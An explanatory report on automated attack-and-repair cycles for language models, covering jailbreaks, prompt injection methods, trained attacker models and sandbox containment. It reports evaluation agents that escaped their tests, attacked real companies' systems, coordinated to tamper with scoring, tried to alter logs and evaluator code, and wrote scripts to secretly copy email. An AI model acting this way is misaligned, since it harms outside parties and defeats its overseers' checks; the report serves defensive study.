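# Automated red-team and blue-team cycles for language models, and the place of human review

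## What an automated attack-and-repair cycle consists of

An automated attack-and-repair cycle tests and strengthens a language model's protections. One model generates attacks, a judge (another model, a fixed rule or a person) decides which ones worked, and a further model proposes a repair. After a test, the developer adopts or drops the repair, and the attacks begin again on the changed system. The main reason to automate is the volume of testing required. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind found its first successful indirect prompt injections against Gemini by hand, but manual work soon could not keep up, partly because a model's behaviour varies from run to run and new versions arrive so quickly.

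The terms "red team" and "blue team" come from security exercises. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a red team as a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attacks on an organisation, and a blue team as the group that defends the organisation's systems against them. In the automated version, an attacker model plays the red team, and a repair agent, a model that proposes changes, plays the blue team. The target is the system under attack. A safeguard is anything that prevents harmful behaviour in the target, such as refusals the model learned in training, filters, written rules or monitoring. A patch is one proposed change to a safeguard or to the model itself.

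Two common kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets the model to break its rules. For example, if a school's homework helper isn't allowed to give away answers, a pupil might get one by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads it aloud. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model reads while it works. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from Atlas, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can click and type. An attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the assistant reads the planted email and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. NIST (2025) points out that prompt injections often harm the user, whereas in a jailbreak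 the user is the attacker.

### One turn of the cycle

The resignation letter can serve for a whole turn. Take an email assistant that can read an inbox, draft replies and send them.

```
 attack → judgement → diagnosis → patch → test → decision → release
    ↑                               ↑                │         │
    │                               └── sent back ───┘         │
    └────────────── next turn: the changed target ─────────────┘
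```

The attacker model starts with a description of what it may control (the text of one incoming email) and what it must make happen (the assistant sends the letter). It works on a copy of the assistant with an invented inbox. In OpenAI's setup for Atlas, the attacker model can try a draft in a simulator, see a full record of the assistant's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft several times before committing to a final version. The attack step passes on the planted email, the user's request and a log of everything the assistant did.

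The judge decides from the log whether the attack worked. For an email assistant, it may be enough to check whether the assistant called the send function with that letter and that address. Shi and colleagues use this type of rule in their tests on Gemini, where the attacker wants private data. An attack counts only if Gemini invokes the function with the attacker's address and the private data, not if it merely writes out the function call as text. The judge passes on its verdict and the log that supports it.

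One successful email doesn't show why the attack worked, so the next step is diagnosis. The repair agent or an engineer varies the attack by changing the wording, changing the user's request, or replacing the email with a calendar invitation. If the assistant obeys every variant, the fault is general. Shi and colleagues say such attacks work because current models do not perfectly separate instructions, which they should trust, from data, which they should not. If one wording works and similar wordings fail, the fault may be narrower and a smaller repair may be enough. Diagnosis produces a description of a class of attacks, with examples. The developer keeps some of these examples as held-out attacks and never gives them to the repair agent.

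The repair agent then proposes a patch, such as a rule that the assistant must show the user any letter before sending it. The patch comes with a claim about what it should stop and what it should leave alone, and the test step checks both. The tester runs the held-out attacks, and the attacker model tries new adaptive attacks, designed against this particular defence. The assistant also does some ordinary work, including awkward cases such as a user who really does want to resign by email.

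Whoever decides on the patch receives it with its stated purpose and the results, and can adopt it, reject it or send it back. On release, the patched assistant replaces the old one, perhaps for a small share of users first, and the developer keeps the old version in case it needs to be restored. The successful attack is added to a collection of past attacks for later tests, and the patched assistant becomes the target of the next round.

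### Three places for a defence

The rule about showing letters is one of several possible repairs. A developer can build a defence into the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The developer can also add a separate filter, usually a smaller model that checks inputs or outputs, or write rules into the system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation) or the software around the model. These three kinds of defence differ a good deal in how easy they are to change. The times below are rough and vary with the developer and the size of the model.

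| Place | Patch for the email assistant | Time to change | Cost | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retrain on planted emails paired with correct replies | Days to weeks | High: computing time, then a fresh test of everything the model does | Restore the earlier weights, and lose whatever else that training run improved |
| Separate filter | Check incoming mail for text addressed to the assistant | Minutes for a new threshold, hours or days for retraining | Moderate, plus a small delay on every request | Restore the old threshold or the old filter |
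| Rules or prompts | Tell the assistant to ignore instructions in emails, or require a click before sending | Minutes for text, longer for software | Low to write, though a prompt edit can affect every conversation | Restore the old text |

Undoing a patch only restores the safeguard. A resignation letter that went out in the meantime stays sent.

Rules and prompts seem preferable for their speed and low cost, and in one of the Gemini experiments a prompt worked surprisingly well. In that experiment, a malicious calendar entry tried to extract the user's passport number. The strongest attack worked on all the test conversations against Gemini 2.0 with no defence. When Shi and colleagues added a warning to the prompt not to expose private information, a version of the attack adapted to the warning worked on 10.8 per cent. Attacks still succeeded against Gemini 2.5, which Google DeepMind had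 retrained on such attacks, in 94.6 per cent of conversations without the warning and 6.2 per cent with it. Retraining did help against a different attack built from random strings of characters, whose success rate on the same scenario fell from 98.6 per cent to zero. The warning also has a drawback, since users sometimes want an assistant to pass on their passport number, for instance to an airline.

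A model can fail to follow a rule in its prompt, but a rule enforced in software applies whatever the model generates. If the send function requires a click from the user, a planted email cannot trigger it alone, though a careless user may still click. NIST notes that attackers can fool filters too, and that a filter built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. In practice, developers combine these defenses. OpenAI, for example, uses retrained weights, monitoring and safety instructions in the model's context for Atlas.

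### Two rates that belong together

Every evaluation of a patch uses two figures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attack works. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses or blocks.

The attack success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by attempt or by scenario. Suppose an attacker model makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds once in eight of them. The success rate is 80 per cent by scenario but 0.8 per cent by attempt. The scenario rate is relevant if a real attacker can keep trying without penalty, and the attempt rate is relevant if monitoring cuts attackers off after a few failures. Shi and colleagues instead take the single best planted text from each method of attack and report the share of unseen test conversations in which it works.

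The attack success rate also depends on the attacker, so a low rate may mean a strong safeguard or a weak attacker. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, ran 10,000 attempts per method against the same target, Meta's Llama-3-70B. A method that combined known harmful requests and tactics at random succeeded in 8.8 per cent of attempts. When an algorithm learned from earlier successes which combinations to try, 45.0 per cent of attempts succeeded.

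It may also mean that the assistant has stopped doing its job. For example, two candidate patches for the email assistant might each be tested on 100 attacks and 1,000 legitimate requests.

| | Attacks that work, of 100 | Legitimate requests refused, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 30 | 10 |
| Patch A | 2 | 250 |
| Patch B | 8 | 15 |

Patch A is better on attack success rate alone, at 2 per cent against 8 for patch B. But if the assistant handles 100,000 legitimate requests and ten attacks a day, patch A stops on average 0.6 more attacks a day than patch B and refuses 23,500 more legitimate requests. That is a bad trade-off for nearly any email product, though it might not be for a system that controls something dangerous. An assistant could score a perfect zero on attack success by refusing everything, or on false refusals by having no safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) similarly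 warns that a model can appear safer because it refuses more.

A filter can also flag too many harmless texts and still fail to stop attacks. Shi and colleagues tested one that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. They set its threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of harmless texts, a rate they already considered high, and the best attack still worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

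### From manual testing to cycles in production

People first did this work by hand, at considerable expense. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. For Llama 2-Chat (2023), Meta had more than 350 people produce 14 batches of attack prompts over several months.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had already described using one model to attack another. A language model wrote half a million questions and put them to a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7 per cent) as offensive. Perez and colleagues used these failures to suggest repairs in all three places: examples to delete from the training data, changes to the chatbot's prompt, and phrases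 to block. They did not carry out the repairs and attack again. They also cautioned that a flawed classifier raises false alarms, in which case people or other classifiers should check what it flags.

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle that trains both an attacker model and its target. In each round the attacker writes variations on the prompts that worked in the previous round, and the target answers them. Two scoring models rate every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The attacker is then trained on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the target on the answers that pass a threshold on both scores. After four rounds, 4.8 per cent of the target's answers to a separate set of attack prompts were unsafe, compared with 31.4 per cent for a model that had not gone through the cycle, and helpfulness had fallen by 3 to 4 per cent. Human raters found a smaller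 drop in unsafe answers, from 17.2 to 8.0 per cent. The human ratings deserve more trust, because the safety scorer that produced the first pair of figures had also selected the training data.

Developers later automated more of the surrounding work. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes using a model to generate the attacker's goals and help judge the results. By May 2025 Google DeepMind was continuously running adaptive attacks against past, current and upcoming versions of Gemini. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that its automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections, and that all users already had a version of the Atlas assistant retrained against it. By July 2026 OpenAI was training its production models with attacks from GPT‑Red, an attacker model trained by self-play. In this method, the attacker trains at the same time as a set of defender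 models, which are rewarded for resisting it and still finishing their tasks.

### Three roles for people

Security exercises have long had a third party besides attackers and defenders. The IADC Lexicon's *Blue Team* entry mentions a neutral "White Team" that sets the rules of the exercise and monitors it. In an automated cycle, people can take that role or be much more directly involved in the attacks and repairs.

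People are most closely involved when they approve each change. The cycle finds the planted email, proposes the rule about showing letters and tests it, then waits for a person to read the results and agree before the change reaches users. This limits the cycle to the speed of its reviewers. Alternatively, the cycle adopts patches on its own while a person supervises and can stop it. The supervisor might notice on a dashboard that refusals of ordinary emails have doubled, halt the cycle and restore the previous version. By then the bad patch has already affected some users, so this role suits changes that are quick to undo better than it suits retraining. People are least involved when they only set the rules: which attacks to look for, what counts as success and how many false refusals are too many. The cycle then runs alone within those limits, and an error in the judge or in a threshold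 reaches the product without review.

*MART* is closest to this last role, since people wrote about 2,400 starting prompts and chose the thresholds, but no one approved individual training examples. Ge and colleagues still intervened during the cycle. They added extra methods of producing safe answers in the first and last rounds, when the cycle yielded too few, and ended it after the fourth round because successful attacks had become too rare to train on. A developer can also mix the roles, for instance by requiring approval for new weights but only supervision for a filter's threshold. In its account of the Atlas cycle, OpenAI does not say who approves a patch.

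## Setting the threat model and containing the test

Before a test begins, someone has to decide what the attacker model may do and record it in a threat model, a short description of the attacker the test is meant to imitate. One product usually needs several threat models, because a stranger who sends an email and a colleague who shares a calendar control different things. A developer that trains its attacker in many test environments, as OpenAI does with GPT‑Red, needs one for each environment.

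### A threat model for the email assistant

| Question | Answer for the planted-email test |
|---|---|
| What does the attacker control? | The subject and body of one email from an outside address. It cannot change the user's request, the system prompt or the other emails. |
| What can it see? | The log of what the test copy read, reasoned and did. It cannot see the judge's code or the held-out attacks. |
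| What counts as success? | The assistant sends the chief executive a letter of resignation that the user neither asked for nor confirmed. |
| What is out of bounds? | Everything outside the test copy: real mailboxes, the internet, other runs, the judge and the software that runs the test. |
| When does it stop? | After 50 drafts, or earlier if it reports that it has found no attack. |

Letting the attacker model see the log gives it an advantage over an outside attacker, who would rarely see more than a reply. The model finds faults sooner with the log, and a patch that survives has withstood stronger attacks than most outsiders could manage. But the attack success rate then overstates what an outsider could do, so a developer who wants to estimate an outsider's success rate has to run the test again without the log.

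Developers need to decide in advance how the success condition applies to borderline cases. For example, the assistant might write the letter but leave it in the drafts folder. Under the condition above, the attack has failed, but a cautious developer might count it as a success because the user could send the draft by mistake. Either choice is defensible if it is made before the results are in. Afterward, it is too easy to pick whichever one makes the patch look better.

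The attacker model's prompt should state boundaries as instructions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the second statement turns out to be false, the agent has no instruction to stay offline.

### Agents that left their tests

In 2026 several developers, including Anthropic, found that their agents had broken into real systems during tests. These were capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, in this case how well it can hack. They differed from attack-and-repair cycles because nobody was patching a target between attempts. The testers had also switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability.

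The largest case began at OpenAI. Its agents had no direct route to the internet, but they could fetch software packages from an internal service, and many runs shared one credential for it. In May, agents began leaving notes for one another on that service, and in late June they gained administrator rights over it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. When the service failed in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and resumed the tests on 7 July. A day later, agents reached the internet through another unknown flaw in the same software. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity only on 19 July.

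The agents' aim matters for anyone designing a cycle. OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated over the improvised message board and more than 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim was to learn how to tamper with the test's automated scoring; getting the answers was secondary. They treated it as a risk that the scorer would check how they had obtained their results. According to the newsletter Platformer, the scorer never read their transcripts, so the effort was wasted.

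In response to the news, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden data they had to find. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model attacked the real one. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, the model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

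Anthropic said that validating every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests could have exposed the problem sooner. The earliest of the three cases went undetected for about three months, a point that US Rep. Casar's office pressed in a letter to the company.

Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. It revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), which also disclosed a fourth case, from January. When Anthropic reran the model from the package case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. One type of monitor, which judges a model's written reasoning, would have missed this case because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. A rule that checks network traffic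 against a list of permitted addresses does not depend on that reasoning.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in July, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI's general security monitoring detected the traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in a follow-up, the same model often continued even when told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised. So it is worth stating the limits in the prompt, but a test needs other safeguards too.

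Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of such cases, adds Meta and Google, both in tests run by Irregular. One testing company's mistakes can evidently affect several developers. The problem continued after the disclosures. On 20 October, about 40 agents in a safety test by the firm Trajectory Labs began scanning the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Interia's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the agents had instructions never to give up on a task that was impossible, and that the model provider's own safeguards were on. Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November.

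### What carries over to a cycle

An attacker model that writes emails needs far fewer tools than a hacking agent, so a breakout on the scale of July's is less likely. But it also runs thousands of times, often with reduced safeguards, and its success is judged automatically.

The attacker model also runs into tasks with no solution. In the test behind OpenAI's incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic and AISI have both responded by adding checks that tasks are solvable. An attack-and-repair cycle can't guarantee solvable tasks, because a good patch leaves the attacker model with nothing to find. The threat model above therefore lets the attacker model report failure and stop. If the cycle trains the attacker model, an honest report of failure should also score better than a success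 obtained outside the permitted limits.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a later disclosure, on 18 November, in which OpenAI said an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from a repair, training models to resist prompt injections, but it isn't certain.

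### Containing the test

Containing the email assistant starts with a mail server that accepts messages but does not deliver them. The calendar and address book are also simulated. Invented companies should have addresses under a reserved domain such as example.com, so that an attack on a fictional company cannot reach a real one.

The network blocks every outgoing connection by default, except the connection to the models if they run elsewhere. Anthropic now asks outside cyber testers to do the same and to run a check before every evaluation. The check has to include indirect routes, since OpenAI's agents got out through the package service. Installing all necessary software beforehand removes that route. OpenAI has since begun restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations. It has also put two independent layers of network control around high-risk runs and added technical controls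 meant to stop a run from changing its own network limits.

Each run should get its own credentials, which work only inside the simulation and expire when the run ends. With a shared credential, agents in separate runs can write to the same place and read each other's notes, as they did at OpenAI. Anthropic also tells testers to keep the model access key outside the sandbox, the isolated computing environment where the agent works.

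The stop control must sit on a system the agents cannot reach, and staff need a rule for when to use it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alert and a suspect evaluation, but let the evaluation run. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds. Anthropic's new monitor for its internal evaluations blocks a suspected escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

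Both companies now use models to attack the containment. Under its plan for "regular automated security testing and remediation", OpenAI has its own models search research environments for weaknesses in software, supporting services and configuration, so that it can fix them before an agent finds them. OpenAI is using its existing security teams for the first assessments and says it is moving towards continuous attacks by agents. Because this attack-and-repair cycle targets the sandbox, it needs its own containment. Anthropic asks testers to have the model try to escape before an evaluation begins. The attempt should be closely supervised, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

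Most of this rests on the companies' own accounts. The investigation by METR (2026) and Redwood Research did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs. In a separate pilot review, the two organisations found several flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, published in October, OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic has given METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems.

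### What the cycle may write

A sealed network does not protect the judge from the agents, because both run inside the test. The developer therefore also has to decide which parts of the cycle the agents may change.

| Item | May the cycle write to it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Yes, but it may not delete any | Writing attacks is the attacker model's job, and later tests need the old ones. |
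| Candidate patches | Yes, in a separate copy | A proposal affects no users until its release. |
| Reports | Yes | Reviewers need an explanation of each patch, which they can check against the logs. |
| Judge | No | An agent that can change the judge can score well without a working attack or a working patch. |
| Held-out attacks | No | Removing the hard ones would make a narrow patch look general. |
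| Logs | No | Without reliable logs, neither the judge nor a reviewer can tell what the assistant did. |
| Pass thresholds | No | If the cycle could raise the limit on false refusals to 30 per cent, patch A from the earlier example, which refused a quarter of legitimate requests, would pass. |
| Approval records | No | A forged entry could release a patch that nobody had read. |

Agents have already attempted some of what the table forbids. OpenAI found that its models had tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, and to inject code into the evaluator's container. None of the observed attempts to alter these records changed the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments whose scoring it could cheat, and in later simulations that model was willing to tamper with its own reward function. A corrupted judge spoils the measurement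 in a capability evaluation, and in a red-team and blue-team cycle that measurement is also used to select patches.

The agents' account permissions should enforce the table, because an agent can ignore a prompt. The software that carries messages between the agents and their tools, not the agents themselves, should write the logs. The repair agent needs to read the logs of successful attacks, but it should not be able to read the held-out attacks, because read access alone would let it fit a patch to them.

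Sometimes the judge is wrong, and the repair agent may be the first to notice. It can report the fault. A person then corrects the judge and reruns the earlier attacks so that the old and new figures remain comparable. Similarly, whatever level of approval a patch requires, the approver records it from their own account.

### Custody of the attacker model

After enough rounds, the attacker model may be the most effective tool for attacking this particular assistant. Its stored attacks record the assistant's faults, some of which stay unfixed for the days or weeks that retraining takes. Outsiders therefore have reason to want both the model and the attacks. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its public systems and made one failed attempt to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive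 information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

The attacker model's weights therefore belong in a store that few accounts can open and that records every access. Anthropic has taken a similar step for its models in general, reducing the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Outside reviewers also need controlled access. For their pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and used a company device that never left the premises. These terms protect the material but make the review somewhat less open, since OpenAI could also redact the public summary.

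Stored attacks are also a risk, because a planted email is still a prompt injection when another model reads it. The repair agent reads it during diagnosis, and a model that summarises the week's attacks for a report may read hundreds. Neither needs to send email or reach the network, so neither should have the tools to do so. If every run can read and add to the store, agents can also use it to influence each other. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on a similar case, in which OpenAI's agents, each in its own sandbox, left instructions in a shared package cache that changed what other agents did. The developer can reduce this risk by having ordinary software, not the agents, choose which stored attacks a new run may see.

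## Generating attacks with a model

Once the test copy of the email assistant is sealed off, the attacker model can start searching for emails that work as attacks. Developers can run this search in three main ways. They can prompt an existing model to refine one attack at a time, let a coding agent rewrite the program that produces the attacks, or train an attacker model by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the behavior that earned rewards more likely.

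| Method | What changes between attempts | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | The text of one attack | No training, but up to hundreds of attempts for every new case | Approaches that its instructions don't suggest |
| Agent that rewrites the strategy | The program that writes the attacks | Model calls only, about $116 for the two runs described below | New techniques, as long as the old ones still work |
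| Trained attacker | The attacker model's weights | Expensive training, then cheap attacks | Anything beyond the first few tricks that earn a reward |

### Refining single attacks

A prompted attacker model receives a goal and drafts an attack. The target model responds, a judge model scores how close the attack came to achieving the goal, and the attacker model uses the score to try again. One widely used version, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), develops several drafts at once and drops those that drift from the goal or score badly.

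TAP needs no training, but it starts its search from scratch for every new case. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) allowed TAP up to 250 attempts per case. They calculated that running TAP and one similar search on all 420 test cases could take 209,160 runs of the target for each defence, so they used 40 cases. They also had to pick attacker models with refusal behaviour removed, because ordinary models often declined to write prompt injections.

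Attacker models that rely on trial and error tend to find a narrow range of attacks. Zymet and colleagues, whose adaptive method beat random combination in the earlier comparison, instead give the attacker model 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics collected from the internet. One request and two tactics can combine in more than 8 trillion ways. A small neural network predicts from past results which combinations will work, and the system never reuses a combination that has already succeeded. The system searches known types of attack well, but it starts from tactics that people have already documented.

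### Rewriting the attack strategy

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes AutoRISE, a Microsoft system in which a coding agent edits the program that generates the attacks. In each cycle, the agent reads the last results, forms a hypothesis about them, changes the program and runs it for five minutes. Three judge models from different companies vote on each attack. The attacks' success rate makes up 60 per cent of the score, and the rest depends on their variety, their novelty and how many kinds of harm and targets they cover. If the score rises, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the old program. The agent may not edit the judges or the scoring but otherwise works freely, with instructions not to ask for permission and to stop only when a person interrupts.

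Gautam and colleagues tested whether this freedom helps by running three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. An agent that could only adjust numbers, such as how often to use each technique, succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts in the later cycles. One that could also add new attack templates reached 64 per cent, and one that could change anything in the program reached 79 per cent. The difference is large, but it comes from a single target, and the best individual cycles of the last two agents were almost the same, at 83 and 85 per cent.

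The two main runs together cost $115.85 and took about 15.4 hours. The agent found 579 jailbreaks against four moderately protected models, at about 7 cents each, and 258 against two better-protected ones, at about 29 cents each. More than half the money in both runs was spent on judging.

The first run produced a set of 200 prompts that worked 40 per cent of the time, on average, on five models the agent had not trained its strategy on. The strongest existing set averaged 23 per cent. Much of the difference comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which is closely related to a model the agent had trained on. Without GPT-4.1-mini, the averages are 28 and 19.5 per cent.

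In the second run, the agent's starting techniques stalled at a success rate of 1 to 2 per cent. The agent then invented the two techniques that account for 97 per cent of that run's jailbreaks. One puts the request into a cipher, and the other places it after a long series of harmless examples. The agent relied mostly on these two techniques even though it could write any program and its score rewarded variety.

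When Gautam and colleagues reran the stored attacks, only about 29 per cent worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43 per cent on o4-mini, because the models' answers vary from run to run. A stored attack may therefore fail once against a patched model even if the patch did nothing. If each attack has a 29 per cent chance of working, a tester needs about nine reruns on the unpatched model to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it work at least once.

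### The attacker for Atlas

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against its Atlas browser agent. In one attempt, a planted email made the agent resign on the user's behalf. OpenAI has not published the attacker's drafts, so the details in steps 1, 3 and 4 of this example are invented.

1. The attacker model proposes an email, perhaps a plain request to write to the chief executive.
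2. A simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that email while doing the user's task.
3. The attacker model reads the trace, the full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The trace might show that the agent noticed the request and set it aside as unrelated to the out-of-office reply.
4. The attacker model revises the email to get past that objection and runs the simulation again.
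5. After several rounds it commits to a final version, and training strengthens or weakens the habits that led to it.

For this attack to succeed, the agent must open the inbox, read the email, abandon the user's request, write a letter and send it. OpenAI says its attacker has steered agents through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. With so many steps, success is rare and shows only at the end. Reinforcement learning suits this problem because it needs only the final result and many attempts. Training by imitation would need good attacks to copy, which a new product doesn't have, and scoring each step would require someone to know in advance which steps matter. Methods that calculate how each word of an attack should change are also a poor fit, as He and colleagues point out, because the agent repeatedly stops writing to use tools.

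But if success is too rare, reinforcement learning fails as well. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, used a common method that has the attacker model write a group of drafts for each goal. A draft scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and training compares each score with the group's:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

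If one draft in a group of eight works, its advantage is about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so the attacker model moves towards the draft that worked. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the attacker model learns nothing. This method reached a success rate of about 60 per cent against an undefended Llama model, but the rate stayed near zero against models with defences, even after long training. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes the same obstacle, since most random attempts fail outright and leave little to learn from.

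Researchers have found several ways to train an attacker when few of its attacks succeed. Wen and colleagues trained their attacker, RL-Hammer, on an easy target and a hard one at the same time, giving it partial credit for breaking only one. It then succeeded in 98 per cent of test cases against GPT-4o, up from none before training. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) pushed their attacker to vary its output while successes were scarce, and gave each rare success extra weight in training.

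OpenAI's attacker can learn more from a failed attack because it sees the agent's reasoning trace. Suppose three emails fail. The agent never opened the first, read and dismissed the second, and wrote the letter for the third but asked the user before sending it. All three score zero, but the third was close to working, and the trace shows what stopped it. OpenAI does not show these traces to outside users. It is hard to say how much they help its own attacker, because OpenAI has published no success rates with or without them. OpenAI does say that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports.

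OpenAI retrains the agent first on the attacks that the current version fails to resist. Engineers can also use the traces to find where monitoring or other safeguards outside the model fell short. To respond to attacks already under way, OpenAI can feed techniques it sees real attackers using into the same cycle.

### Thousands of attacks, a few tricks

Once an attacker model finds a trick that works, training does little to push it towards a second, because repeating the first earns the same reward and is easier. Yin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which training on a few early successes makes the model's drafts more alike, which lowers the chance of finding anything different and so makes later drafts even more alike. Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer often settled on fixed sentences that it placed before and after any goal. They note that a person could then reuse those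 sentences in attacks without the model.

One remedy is to reward variety, but variety is hard to measure. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewarded an attacker for diversity as it wrote a series of prompt injections. This raised their variety to about that of attacks from a simple prompt. The paper also prints sample attacks for readers to compare, because its measures were not enough to judge variety.

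Wen and colleagues tried four ways of rewarding the attacker for variety, based on shared words or on similarity of meaning. Measured variety went up, but the attacker often earned the reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text before the same trick.

Such measures can both overstate and understate how much attacks differ. Two emails can exploit the same weakness by telling the assistant that its task is already finished, yet look very different because one asks for a bank transfer and the other for a file, with different account numbers, addresses and file names. Two emails with nearly identical wording may work for different reasons if one adds a second trick in a single line. AutoRISE's variety score also compares whole texts, which may be why it did not prevent the agent from relying on two techniques.

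He and colleagues tested how the choice of attacker affects a defence trained on its attacks. They had PISmith and RL-Hammer attack the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 new tasks, with three kinds of attack not used in training either copy. The most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11.

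They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second retraining method, in which the model copies correct actions instead of learning from rewards. They also tried a third collection, from their own attacker, PIPETTE.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
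| Llama-8B, copying | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 | 5 | 1 |

*Tasks hijacked out of 40, under the most successful of three attacks.*

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups and the slightly stronger one in the fourth, Qwen3-4B with copying. The gap is only one or two tasks in every setup except the first, where the counts were 19 and 11, so the evidence against PISmith's collection comes mostly from that one comparison. The researchers also deliberately chose 40 hard tasks, on which simple attacks had already broken the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary task would go wrong.

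The low numbers for copying also came with a drop in the share of ordinary tasks Llama-8B completed, from 40 per cent before retraining to about 16 per cent after copying on either RL-Hammer's or PISmith's collection.

Still, the results are enough to show that a larger collection of attacks does not guarantee a better defence. As Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a vendor's claim to have tested its agent on thousands of successful attacks means little on its own, because many of them may be the same attack.

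PIPETTE tries to measure the trick itself. A language model reads each working attack and writes a short explanation of how it diverts the target, leaving out the particular task. The system condenses these explanations into a dictionary of 32 recurring techniques. Another model then grades how fully the known techniques explain each new attack, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. The attacker earns an additional reward:

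extra reward = success × (1 − share explained)

Here success is scored as 1 or 0, so a strange email that doesn't work earns no reward, and a reworded version of an old trick earns almost none. The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old techniques in it, so the attacker can't return to an earlier trick and be rewarded for it again.

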